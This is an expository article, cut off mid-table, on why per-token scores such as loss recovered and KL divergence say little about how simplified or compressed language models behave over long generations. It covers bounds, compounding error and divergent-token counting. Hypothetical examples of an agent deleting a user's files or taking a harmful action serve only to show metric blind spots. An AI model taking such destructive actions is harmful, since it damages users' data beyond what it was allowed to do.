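# Next-token scores and long-run behavior: judging which internal details of a language model matter

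## What a per-token score measures when internal detail is removed

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how a neural network computes its outputs. A large language model contains too many internal quantities for a person to follow, so they work with a simplified model, which is the same network with some internal detail removed, replaced or averaged out. This is a form of coarse-graining, a term from statistical physics for replacing a detailed description with one that has fewer variables. In physics, the theory of renormalization provides a rule for choosing which variables to keep, but interpretability has no agreed rule of that kind. Researchers must still judge whether the missing detail matters, and they usually rely on a per-token score, a number that compares how the original and simplified models predict the next token.

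### Language models, agents and ways of removing detail

A token is a word or a piece of a word. Given some text, a language model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. These probabilities form the next-token distribution. To generate text, a program draws one token from the distribution, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. A chain of reasoning can take thousands of such steps, and every sampled token becomes part of the input to all later steps. An agent is a language model whose output can trigger actions, such as running a command or opening a web page. The program adds the result of the action, called an observation, to the text before the model continues.

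The network passes vectors of numbers, called activations, through a stack of layers. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the vector at each position separately. Ablation replaces an activation with an uninformative value, usually zero or the average over a dataset. Activation patching replaces it with the value the same component takes on a different input. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) prefer patching, arguing that zeros and averages push the network into states far from any it would actually reach.

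A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximates an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction stands for a recognizable concept. The difference between the sum and the original activation is the reconstruction error. A transcoder uses the same kind of sum to predict an MLP's output from its input. A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that accounts for its behavior on some task. Researchers test a circuit by ablating or patching everything outside it.

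### Loss, loss recovered and KL divergence

Cross-entropy loss at one position is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Researchers average it over many positions. Because the raw number means little alone, they often rescale it. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for sparse autoencoders, define loss recovered as

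(*H\** − *H*₀) / (*H*orig − *H*₀),

where *H*orig is the original model's loss, *H\** the loss with the autoencoder's reconstruction in place of the activation, and *H*₀ the loss with the activation set to zero. A value of 1 means that the loss has not changed, and 0 means that the reconstruction is no better than zeros.

KL divergence compares two whole distributions. If *P* is the original model's distribution and *Q* is the simplified model's, the divergence is the sum of *P* ln(*P*/*Q*) over all tokens, measured in nats. It is zero only when the distributions are identical.

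Take a vocabulary of three tokens, and suppose that the ablated model guesses uniformly:

| Next token | Original probability | Simplified probability | Ablated probability | Original loss | Simplified loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| north | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| south | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.33 | 1.20 | 2.30 |
| east | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.33 | 2.30 | 1.20 |

If the text continues with "north", the original and simplified models both have a loss of 0.51. The ablated model's loss is 1.10, so loss recovered is (0.51 − 1.10)/(0.51 − 1.10) = 1, a perfect score. But the KL divergence between the original and simplified models is 0.6 ln 1 + 0.3 ln 3 + 0.1 ln(1/3), or 0.22 nats. Uniform guessing is 0.20 nats from the original, so by this measure the simplified model is a slightly worse copy than uniform guessing.

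The loss depends only on the token that occurred. If the text had continued with "south", the simplified model's loss would have been 1.10 higher than the original's, and if it had continued with "east", 1.10 lower. Weighting these changes by the original model's probabilities gives 0.3 × 1.10 − 0.1 × 1.10 = 0.22, which is the KL divergence again. KL is the average rise in loss over the tokens the original model might have produced, whereas a measured rise in loss uses only the token in the corpus. Across a long corpus, the rises and falls partly cancel.

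Researchers also rescale KL divergence, but not always in the same way. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives the SAEBench version as one minus the reconstruction's divergence divided by the zero-ablated model's, with the original distribution as the first argument in both divergences. *C²R* (2026) writes the same score with the original distribution second. In the three-token example, the first convention yields about −0.09 and the second about +0.09, so published scores with the same name may not be comparable.

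The choice of baseline can mislead more seriously. If zero ablation raises a model's loss from 2 to 13 nats, a reconstruction that raises it to 3 recovers 91 percent of the loss, although a full nat is an enormous deterioration for a language model. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses a more informative scale, the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it first reached the simplified version's loss. The paper splits the weights of a 67-million-parameter model into about 10,000 active pieces, of which 205 are needed at an average position. The original model's final loss is 2.71. Randomly weakening the pieces not needed at a position raises the loss to 2.84, which the original had reached with 27 percent of its compute. Keeping only the pieces with an estimated importance above one half raises it to 3.02, equivalent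 to 8 percent. Measured against uniform guessing over the model's 50,277 tokens, which gives a loss of about 10.8 nats, the 3.02 version would still recover about 96 percent of the loss.

An autoencoder can thus easily reach a high value of loss recovered, and high values are hard to tell apart. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one autoencoder for the model Qwen3-8B scores 0.948 after 5 million training tokens and 0.958 after 500 million. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes a stricter comparison, using autoencoders whose dictionary directions could move only slightly during training. These closely matched fully trained autoencoders of a common type on loss and KL, and sometimes beat them. A good score is therefore weak evidence that the dictionary holds the concepts the model uses.

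### Why output scores displaced reconstruction error

An alternative is to measure how far the simplified activation lies from the original one. Early autoencoders were trained to minimize the square of this distance. But experiments on the language model GPT-2 small in March 2024 showed that changes of the same distance can affect the model's output differently. The experiments replaced activations with autoencoder reconstructions, and separately with random points at the same distance from the original, across 2 million tokens. In the residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds its output, the reconstructions changed the next-token distribution 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points, measured by KL. The whole distribution of KL values shifted, so the gap was not due to a few extreme tokens. For attention outputs, the ratio was between 0.9 and 1.7.

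Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, replicated the gap but disputed that it showed anything abnormal about autoencoders. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, while the random points spread evenly in all directions. When Lee and Heimersheim perturbed activations along directions with realistic variation, the KL was generally close to that of the autoencoder errors, though the match varied considerably by layer. This result weakens the criticism of autoencoders, but the objection to judging errors by distance still holds, because two errors of equal length can have very different effects on the output, depending on their direction.

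In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders to minimize KL directly. At layer 6 of GPT-2 small, a conventional autoencoder needed about 69 active directions per token to hold the rise in loss to 0.145, while one trained on KL needed about 28. But the KL-trained autoencoder made activations in later layers differ much more from the original model's, which suggests that the network was reaching similar predictions by a different route. Adding a penalty on those differences restored most of the original route, with 37 active directions and a slightly lower loss.

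Full training of this kind takes a lot of compute. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, found that adding KL to the objective for only the last 25 million tokens cut the excess loss by 20 to 50 percent. Results on other tests of autoencoder quality were mixed, and some scores fell. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google's researchers used the same short procedure on some of their public autoencoders for the Gemma 3 models.

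Circuit research has relied on KL divergence for longer. Conmy and colleagues' ACDC algorithm works backwards through the model's graph of connections, patching one at a time and computing the KL divergence between the full model and what remains. It leaves a connection out if removing it raises the divergence by less than a chosen threshold. For prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where the model should continue with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections. The per-token score here is the relevance criterion, the rule for deciding which details the simplified description must keep.

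A per-token criterion is only as strict as the removals it covers. Bushnaq and colleagues also train on KL divergence, but they search for the combination of supposedly unneeded pieces whose removal does the most damage. The divergence was 0.83 nats after 20 steps of that search and 40 nats after 320, so the result depends heavily on how the removals are chosen. The larger figure does not necessarily count against the method, because they do not regard complete robustness as desirable.

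Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, rely most heavily on output scores. They kept only the most active neurons in each MLP and added a trained linear correction. The result reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately than a transcoder did, but had a lower KL. They conclude that some of the structure in transcoders "is not relevant to model behavior". This follows for next-token predictions on the text they scored, but they did not measure whether it also holds for what the model does over a long run.

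### How much of the distribution should a simplified model preserve?

Researchers disagree about whether a faithful copy of a model should preserve every probability. Some say it should, since two models can agree on the correct token and differ on all the others, as in the three-token example. Others doubt that every difference deserves an explanation. If the original model gives the correct token a much higher probability than the simplified model does, the simplification has probably removed something interesting. But changes in the other tokens' probabilities may be noise that a good explanation should leave out. This view is awkward when the original model is confidently wrong and the simplification changes how it is wrong.

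KL divergence weights each token by the original model's probability, so changes to tokens to which the original model gave low probability count for little. For example, if a token's probability falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent and one other token takes up the difference, the divergence is only 0.014 nats. That weighting seems sensible for a single prediction, but less obviously so when the model samples thousands of tokens in a row, because options with a probability of 1 percent then come up regularly.

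*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports that KL became unstable once reinforcement learning had made a model's answers nearly deterministic. Large values then partly reflected the difficulty of comparing two sharply peaked distributions, so the paper uses gradients as its main measure in such cases.

A similar dispute arises in the standard tests for circuits. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) start from the logit difference, the gap between the model's raw scores for two candidate answers. They define a circuit's faithfulness as the fraction of the full model's gap it retains, relative to a model with everything ablated. They then summarize faithfulness over many circuit sizes in two ways. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and rewards circuits that perform the task well.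 The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and rewards circuits that match the full model, including components that hurt its performance. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD gives a worse score to a method that correctly finds harmful components, because the method includes them early and so lowers the circuit's faithfulness.

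*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) reports that both summaries remain in common use. It adds a test of necessity because components outside a circuit may compensate when the circuit is removed. Other recent circuit papers report task accuracy, KL or both. Accuracy alone is a loose constraint, since *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found two circuits in GPT-2 that each solved a standard grammatical task perfectly while sharing only 4.1 percent of their combined connections. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) therefore pairs accuracy with KL. For autoencoders, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) calls SAEBench, which includes loss recovered, the de facto standard. Karvonen and colleagues themselves call the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity necessary but not sufficient for judging an autoencoder.

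Loss measures the prediction of one token, the logit difference compares two tokens, and KL covers the whole vocabulary. All three scores concern a single next token.

### Where the score comes from

A per-token score depends on the text and the token positions used to compute it, as well as on the formula, so two researchers can use the same formula and still measure different things.

A score at the edited position compares only the two models' predictions immediately after the change. Circuit studies do something similar when they patch components throughout a prompt but measure the result only where the answer should appear. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) computes KL at the final position, and *MechRL* (2026) computes it at the prediction position. This suits a task whose answer is one token, but it misses any effect on later predictions. In the 2024 experiments on GPT-2 small,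 for example, replacing only the activation at position 32 also changed the predictions at later positions, which depend on earlier activations through attention.

Fixed-text scoring measures some of these later effects. The researcher runs both models over existing text, usually from a corpus, and averages the score over all positions, so an edit at one position can affect the predictions scored at the next fifty. But the text doesn't change. If the simplified model would have written "south" where the corpus has "north", it still receives "north" as input at the next position, so it never continues from its own output. Loss recovered in SAEBench is a score of this type.

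An on-policy score uses text written by the model under study. For example, *Features as Rewards* (2026) compares a base model with a further-trained version by averaging KL over completions from each, always using the model that wrote the text as the reference. This choice matters because, as *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) explains, per-token divergences add up to a divergence between whole texts only if the reference model wrote the text. Scoring a simplified model on the original model's text measures how well it predicts the original's behavior in situations the original reached. Only text written by the simplified model includes the situations that its own errors lead to, which for an agent include files it has changed and commands it has already run.

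## What a small per-token score guarantees about a long generation

By the chain rule for KL divergence, per-token divergences add up when the original model wrote the text. This is the firmest link between a per-token score and long-run behavior. But the sum grows with the length of the text, and after a few thousand tokens even a very small score may put no limit on how much the behavior can change.

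### The chain rule for sequences and agents

Let *P* be the original model and *Q* the simplified one. The probability that *P* writes a particular text of *n* tokens is a product of next-token probabilities:

*P*(*y*₁ … *y*ₙ) = *P*(*y*₁) × *P*(*y*₂ | *y*₁) × … × *P*(*y*ₙ | *y*₁ … *y*ₙ₋₁).

The same holds for *Q*. The logarithm of the ratio *P*/*Q* is therefore a sum with one term per position. Each term compares the probabilities that the two models gave to the token at that position, given its prefix, which is everything before it. The KL divergence between whole texts is the average of this sum over texts that *P* writes. For a fixed prefix, averaging one term over *P*'s choice of next token gives the next-token KL at that prefix, by definition. So

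KL between whole texts = average over texts from *P* of (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ),

where *d*ₜ is the next-token KL at position *t*. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) sets out this proof for language models, and *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) traces the general rule to a standard textbook. The texts need not have equal lengths. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) states the rule for outputs of random length, where the sum simply runs to the end of each output.

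In the earlier three-token example, the first token contributes 0.22 nats. Suppose the next-token KL at the second position is 0.1 nats after "north", 0.5 after "south" and 0 after "east". The original model writes these words with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the second position contributes 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.21 nats. The KL divergence between the two models' distributions over two-token texts is therefore 0.22 + 0.21 = 0.43 nats.

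The rule also lets researchers estimate the quantity by sampling some texts from the original model, computing both next-token distributions at every position, adding up the divergences in each text and averaging the totals. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) points out that the definition itself involves a sum over all possible strings, which nobody can compute.

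An agent's trajectory contains observations as well as the model's own tokens, and its probability includes a factor for each observation. If both models face the same environment, the same history of actions and observations gives the same distribution over the next observation, so these factors are equal in *P* and *Q* and cancel in the ratio. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) builds the same assumption into its definition of a trajectory distribution. The KL divergence between trajectories is then the sum of the next-token divergences at the tokens the model wrote, with the observations included in the prefixes. The cancellation fails if the environment reacts to something outside the history. For example, a simplified model that runs more slowly might trigger time limits that the original never reaches.

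Per-token scores work best when they are computed on the original model's own runs and summed. The total then reflects every difference between the two models' distributions over sequences, and it is zero only if both models produce every sequence with the same probability. Multiplying the per-token average by the length gives the same total.

However, the distributions must be the ones the program samples from. Suppose the original model gives two tokens probabilities of 50.1 and 49.9 percent, and the simplified model swaps them. The KL divergence is only 0.000008 nats. But a program that always takes the most probable token will choose a different token with each model every time. The chain rule still applies if the researcher treats the selection rule as part of the model, but the divergence is then infinite because each model gives zero probability to the other's choice.

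The KL divergence also depends on which model produces the runs. Suppose the original agent never deletes a user's files, while the simplified one does so in 5 percent of runs and otherwise behaves identically. Every run of the original is 95 percent as likely under the simplified agent, so the divergence is −ln 0.95, or about 0.05 nats. Over 5,000 tokens, that averages about 0.00001 nats per token. If the simplified agent produces the runs instead, the divergence is infinite, because the original never deletes files. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (Franca and Tong, 2026) describes the same asymmetry. Scoring real text heavily penalizes a model for missing things that occur in the reference, while scoring generated text heavily penalizes it for producing things that do not.

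### What changes when the prefixes come from a corpus

Franca and Tong also explain that the loss on a corpus equals the entropy of the corpus text plus the KL divergence from the corpus distribution to the model. The entropy is the same for both models, so a rise in loss measures only how much further the simplified model is from the corpus distribution. The rise can be small even when the two models differ greatly, as in the three-token example.

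Computing the KL divergence between the two models at each corpus position removes that problem, but the prefixes still have the wrong weights. If the corpus always has "north" in the example above, the sum is 0.22 + 0.1 = 0.32 nats instead of 0.43. A sum computed this way can be higher or lower than the divergence between the two models' texts.

The error can be large when a model's own writing differs from the corpus. Suppose two models differ only immediately after a phrase that a reasoning model uses to start checking its work, and the divergence there is 1 nat. If the phrase precedes one corpus position in 100,000, the average score on the corpus is 0.00001 nats, which suggests a total of 0.05 nats over 5,000 tokens. If the model uses the phrase 20 times in a 5,000-token chain of reasoning, the true total is 20 nats. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*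 (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar construction, with a large divergence after one rare prefix, to prove that a small total cannot limit the largest divergence at any single prefix.

A researcher can save transcripts that the original model wrote and score both models on them later. The chain rule still holds, as long as the prompts and sampling settings match those of the intended use.

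### From nats to the probability of an outcome

Most people want to know whether the simplified model will solve fewer problems or take a harmful action more often, rather than its divergence in nats. Total variation distance bounds these changes. It is half the sum of |*P* − *Q*| over all possible texts, and it equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models assign to any event. An event can be any property of a run, such as a correct final answer or a deleted file. If a task's score lies between 0 and 1, the average score also cannot change by more than the total variation distance.

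Pinsker's inequality converts one measure into the other:

total variation ≤ √(KL/2).

Suppose a simplified model has a low average KL divergence of 0.001 nats per token on text generated by the original. Over 5,000 tokens the sum is 5 nats, and Pinsker's inequality limits the change in any event's probability to √(5/2), or about 1.58. This bound rules nothing out, because no probability can change by more than 1. The bound reaches 1 at 2 nats, after 2,000 tokens. For the inequality to guarantee that no event's probability changes by more than 0.05 over 5,000 tokens, the total must be at most 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 nats, or 0.000001 nats per token. The table shows the largest change the inequality permits at different scores and lengths.

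| Average KL per token (nats) | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.22 | 0.71 | no limit |
| 0.0001 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 0.00001 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| 0.000001 | 0.007 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

A better inequality would not help much. The Bretagnolle-Huber bound never exceeds 1, but at 5 nats it still allows a change of 0.997.

Changes close to these limits do occur. Suppose the original model chooses between two synonyms with equal probability at every step, and the simplified model chooses one of them 52.2 percent of the time. This makes its score worse by 0.001 nats per step. After 5,000 steps, the original will have used the favored synonym about 2,500 times and the simplified model about 2,612 times, with a typical random variation of only 35. The chance that the count exceeds 2,556 is about 6 percent for the original and 94 percent for the simplified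 model. The probability of this event differs by almost 0.9 between the models, but nobody cares about the event. Total variation covers all events, including this one, whereas a measure that weights differences by their effect on the outcome could ignore it.

The opposite case shows why the threshold of 0.000001 is so strict. Suppose the two models agree everywhere except at a single decision, where the original chooses the successful option 50 percent of the time and the simplified model chooses it 60 percent of the time. The divergence is 0.02 nats, or 0.000004 per token when averaged over 5,000 tokens. Pinsker's inequality limits the change in success probability to 0.10, which equals the actual change. Success rates can therefore differ by ten points even when the average divergence is tiny, if the whole difference between the models falls on one important token.

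Similarity between two models is much easier to guarantee over short stretches of text than over whole texts. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) bounds how well any test could tell two models apart from a window of *k* tokens at a random place in a text of *n* tokens. The bound is √(*k*·KL/(2*n*)), where KL is the KL divergence between the models over whole texts. If that divergence is 5 nats over 5,000 tokens, the bound is 0.07 for a ten-token window and 0.22 for a hundred-token window. A reader who compares short excerpts may therefore find almost no difference between two models whose whole texts could differ almost entirely.

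Yao, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured the growth of the sum directly in *VeriCache*. They compressed a language model's stored keys and values, the activations that later positions read through attention, to a quarter of their size. The next-token distributions then differed by about 0.023 nats per step, and the total reached about 6 nats after 250 steps. At that rate, Pinsker's bound gives no information after 87 tokens. Yao and colleagues interpret the 6 nats as a 400-fold mismatch, since *e*⁶ is about 400. The compressed model typically gives a text written by the original about 1/400 of the probability that the original gave it. The compressed model is not necessarily 400 times less likely to do the job, because many different texts can do the same job.

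Their task results still show damage from compression. When Qwen3-Coder-30B was tested on coding and tool calling, a score that gives partial credit for overlapping text stayed above 75 percent of its uncompressed level. But the share of code changes in a valid format fell almost to zero, and the share of function calls with every name and argument correct fell below 10 percent. Both tasks require every part of the output to be right, so they are unusually sensitive to a few wrong tokens.

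Some published bounds look far worse than Pinsker's because they limit a different quantity. A classical bound from reinforcement learning, for example, limits the error in an approximation used to train the model. Li and colleagues calculate that it gives 1,677 for a 4,096-token response when the divergence is at most 0.0001 nats at every prefix, although the reward cannot exceed 1. If the divergences sum to 0.01 nats over the whole response, their own improvements reduce the bound to 8.2, which is still too large to be informative. With the same sum, Pinsker's inequality limits the change in average reward itself to 0.07. Training theorists have also moved from worst-case divergences towards averages over sampled text. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a version of the training bound that uses the average total variation, and finds it tighter for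 long responses.

### Two runs with matched randomness

Another way to compare the models is to run both with the same random numbers and measure how long their outputs stay identical, a method called coupling. At any shared prefix, the random choices can be matched so that the two models pick the same token with probability 1 minus the total variation distance between their next-token distributions. If that distance is at most 0.001 at every prefix, they agree at each step with probability at least 0.999. The guaranteed probability that they have agreed on every token is then about one half after 693 tokens and 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7 percent, after 5,000.

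This condition is also stricter than a score of 0.001 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, that KL divergence allows a total variation distance of up to 0.022, at which the guaranteed probability falls to one half after about 30 tokens. *ROTE* (2026), a benchmark for memorization, uses similar arithmetic to explain why a model can predict nearly every next symbol correctly when given the true prefix and still fail to reproduce a long sequence.

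In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) compared real language models with edited copies, using the same randomness for both. Their method adds a random number to the model's raw score for each token, chooses the token with the highest total, and reuses the same random numbers in the edited copy. The models continued 500 Wikipedia openings by up to 25 tokens. One edit to GPT2-XL, which moved the Louvre from Paris to Rome, should not have affected these continuations, but it changed them by an edit distance of roughly 10 to 15 percent. This was among the most precise interventions they tested. They attribute the drift to small differences in token choice that accumulate as the model continues from its own words. These were deliberate edits rather than simplifications, so the size of the effect may not carry over to simplified models.

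Identical text is a much stronger requirement than identical results, because after the runs separate, the simplified model may word the same step differently and still reach the same answer. The 0.7 percent is a guaranteed minimum for exact agreement and does not imply that the other 99.3 percent of runs go wrong. Whether a run goes wrong depends on whether any of the differing tokens are divergent tokens, which change the meaning or result of what follows.

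### When errors compound

Researchers in imitation learning studied this problem before large language models existed. In imitation learning, a program learns to copy an expert, such as a human driver, from recordings of the expert's actions. The recordings contain only situations the expert reached, so one mistake can put the learner in a situation it has never seen, where it is more likely to make another.

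Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound on the extra loss that grows with the square of the horizon, the number of steps. If the learner errs with probability *ε* in situations from the recordings and the loss at each step is at most 1, the extra loss over *n* steps is at most *n*²*ε*. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains the square. The first mistake comes at step *t* with probability *ε*(1 − *ε*)ᵗ⁻¹, and in the worst case the learner never recovers. There are *n* chances to make the first mistake, and each can lead to errors on up to *n* steps.

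*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each output in a sequence from the previous one. If the program has an error rate of 0.001 and always receives the correct previous output, it averages 5 mistakes in 5,000 steps. If it has to use its own outputs, the paper's formula gives about 2,250 mistakes, because one mistake makes the following outputs wrong until a second mistake happens to reverse the first.

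Ross and colleagues also give a bound that depends on how well mistakes can be corrected. If an expert who took over after any single wrong action could limit the extra cost to *u*, and the learner's error rate on its own runs is *ε*, the total extra cost over *n* steps is at most *unε*. With *u* = 3 and an error rate of 0.001, that is at most 15 over 5,000 steps. *u* is small when a reasoning model notices and corrects a slip in its arithmetic, but it may be large when an agent has sent the wrong email. The error rate in this second bound is measured on the learner's own runs, so a score on the expert's recordings cannot replace it.

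Foster and colleagues found that the dependence on horizon can disappear. They assume that the learner minimizes the logarithmic loss used to train language models, that some setting of its parameters reproduces the expert exactly, that it uses the same parameters at every step, and that the total reward for a run has a fixed maximum. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the learner's reward then falls short of the expert's by at most a constant times ln(*N*)/*m*, where *m* is the number of recorded runs and *N* is the number of candidate models. This bound does not depend on the length of a run. If the expert acts randomly, the shortfall shrinks more slowly as *m* grows, but it still need not grow with the horizon. In their experiments, longer runs did not make imitation worse for a simulated walking robot or an Atari game, but the results for language generation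 were less clear-cut.

This does not contradict the chain rule. Foster and colleagues bound the distance between distributions over whole trajectories. If that distance stays constant as the runs get longer, the average error per step must be shrinking. This is possible because longer recordings contain more steps to learn from. But when a researcher deletes detail from a finished model, there is no reason to expect the error per token to shrink as the answers get longer.

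A simplified model usually violates the second assumption as well, because no setting of its remaining parts can reproduce the original exactly. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) show in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that sequence length matters again in this case. Even if none of the available models gives extremely low probabilities, ordinary next-token training can select one whose squared distance from the target, measured over whole sequences, exceeds that of the best available model by a factor that grows at least in proportion to the length. If extremely low probabilities are allowed, the factor has no upper limit. They also prove that no training objective that sums per-token losses can avoid this growth. The result is relevant to autoencoders and other replacement parts that researchers fit by minimizing KL divergence, but it doesn't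 show that any particular one behaves this badly.

*Looped Latent Attention* (O'Neill and Reid, 2026) includes cases where a compressed model did well and cases where it did badly, even though Pinsker's bound guaranteed nothing in either. O'Neill and Reid compressed the stored activations of Ouro-1.4B, a language model that passes each token through the same layers four times. One version with fourfold compression had a KL divergence of about 0.06 nats per token on its training text. If that rate held during generation, Pinsker's bound would guarantee nothing after 34 tokens. This version still solved 80.0 percent of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, compared with 79.4 percent for the original model. On the harder problems in MATH-500, which need longer solutions, fourfold compression reduced accuracy from 74 to 43 percent and raised the share of runs with no final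 answer from 2 to 15 percent.

O'Neill and Reid then tuned the compression on text that the compressed model had written itself, using the original model's next-token distributions as the target. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose to 66 percent, and only 3 percent of runs lacked an answer. The compressed activations still held most of what the model needed, so much of the earlier loss came from situations that the first round of tuning had not covered. At 21-fold compression, the same tuning reduced unfinished runs from 11 to 5 percent but did not improve accuracy. O'Neill and Reid take this as a sign that the compression had discarded information the task required.

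## Finding the few tokens where a difference changes the result

Suppose an agent's run is 5,000 tokens long, and at one token it chooses between a harmful action and a harmless one. The original model takes the harmful action with probability 0.1 and the simplified model with probability 0.001. The two models agree everywhere else. The KL divergence at the decision is

0.1 ln(0.1/0.001) + 0.9 ln(0.9/0.999) = 0.46 − 0.09 = 0.37 nats,

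which averages to about 0.00007 nats per token over the run. The harmless preference for one synonym over another, in the earlier example, cost 0.001 nats per token, nearly 14 times as much. A researcher who ranked the two simplifications by average KL would prefer the one that changes the risk of harm a hundredfold.

A change in loss can be even more misleading. In nine runs out of ten, the original takes the harmless action. The simplified model gives that action a higher probability than the original does, so its loss at the decision is 0.10 nats lower in those runs. Its loss is higher only in the tenth run, by 4.6 nats.

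To find tokens where a difference changes the result, a researcher first lets the original model write complete runs. The simplified model then reads each run, and the researcher records the divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at every position, without averaging. At the positions with the largest values, the researcher inserts each model's preferred token in turn, lets the run continue, and compares the results. Repeating the search on the simplified model's own runs is useful because they may contain decisions that the original never faces. Comparing the distributions takes little compute because a model can read a finished run in one pass. The continuations take much more, since each may be thousands of tokens long, and much of the research on this problem tries to shorten them or test fewer positions. The same search can also use sentences of reasoning or steps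 of an agent's run instead of tokens.

### Counting changed tokens

An early proposal was to count the tokens on which two models disagree. Deiseroth, Meuer and colleagues (2023) proposed this in *Divergent Token Metrics* as a replacement for perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the average loss. In their method, the original model completes a prompt by greedy decoding, always choosing the most probable token. The researcher then runs the compressed model on this completion and marks each position where its most probable token is different. The share of divergent tokens is the number of marked positions, or how often someone would have to correct the compressed model to keep it on the original's text. The first divergent token is the number of tokens before the first mark. Divergent tokens include harmless changes of wording.

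Deiseroth and colleagues prove that two models can have almost equal perplexity on a text and still choose different tokens at every position under greedy decoding. This can happen when the top two tokens are nearly tied at every position, as in the earlier example of 50.1 and 49.9 percent. The proof doesn't establish that compression usually produces such a pair of models.

They also give a bound in the other direction, using the compressed model's loss on the original's greedy text:

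number of changed tokens ≤ (length × average loss) / ln 2.

If the compressed model ranks another token highest, it can give the original's token a probability of at most one half, so each disagreement adds at least ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the total loss. A compressed model with an average loss of 0.01 nats over 5,000 tokens can disagree on at most 72 of them. To guarantee no disagreements on those tokens, the average must be below 0.00014 nats. But a high loss doesn't imply many disagreements. Two identical models never disagree, but their loss is high wherever many tokens are about equally likely.

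Deiseroth and colleagues used the first divergent token to decide how many weights to remove from each part of Llama-2-13B. They removed more than 90 percent of the weights in 40 of its 160 attention components while keeping perplexity below 10. But they looked for the first disagreement within only 100 tokens and judged the final models by loss and standard benchmarks, so the experiment provides little evidence about long reasoning. Counts based on greedy choices also miss the harmful action in the example above. The count there is zero because both models give the harmless action the higher probability, at 0.9 and 0.999.

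Benchmark accuracy can also hide changes. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) reports results for six methods of quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. The methods changed accuracy on seven tasks by at most 2 percent, but up to 13.6 percent of the answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. On GSM8K, which requires several steps of reasoning, 12 to 30 percent of answers changed under one family of methods.

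The gains and losses nearly cancel because models tend to choose wrong answers by smaller margins, so those answers change more often. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, Llama 2 70B's top two options were 0.76 apart in probability when its answer was right and 0.43 apart when it was wrong. One form of 4-bit quantization changed 5.0 percent of its right answers and 13.2 percent of its wrong ones. Each question has four options, so about a third or more of the changed wrong answers should become right.

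Dutta and colleagues recommend KL divergence as an additional test because, across compressed models, it had a rank correlation of 0.981 with the number of changed MMLU answers. *G²PTQ* (2026), which proposes a quantization method, cites this and later work to support its claim that KL is more dependable than perplexity or question-answering accuracy. This is good evidence for short answers. An MMLU answer is a single letter, so the KL divergence covers little besides the token that decides the result, whereas in a chain of reasoning that token may be one of thousands.

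### Telling neutral differences from divergent ones

*R2R* (Fu, Ge and colleagues, 2025) counts changed tokens and also examines what follows them. It compares two reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 family, with 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters. The small model is a separate network, not a simplified copy of the large one, but the same comparison works for an original and a simplified model.

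The large model answered 2,094 questions, producing 7.6 million tokens. Fu and colleagues then ran the small model on these answers and compared the two models' most probable tokens at each position. They labeled a position identical if the two tokens matched. If not, they made two copies of the text so far, added the small model's token to one and the large model's token to the other, and had the large model continue both to the end of the sentence. They used another model, Qwen2.5-72B, to judge whether the meaning, reasoning or conclusion had changed. They labeled the token divergent if any of these had changed and neutral if not.

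For example, the large model began an answer with "Let's" where the small model preferred "Let us", a neutral difference. Later the large model wrote that 9999² is hard and started to rewrite it, while the small model's token led straight to a numerical value. This was a divergent token because it changed how the calculation proceeded.

| Type of question | Tokens | Different | Divergent |
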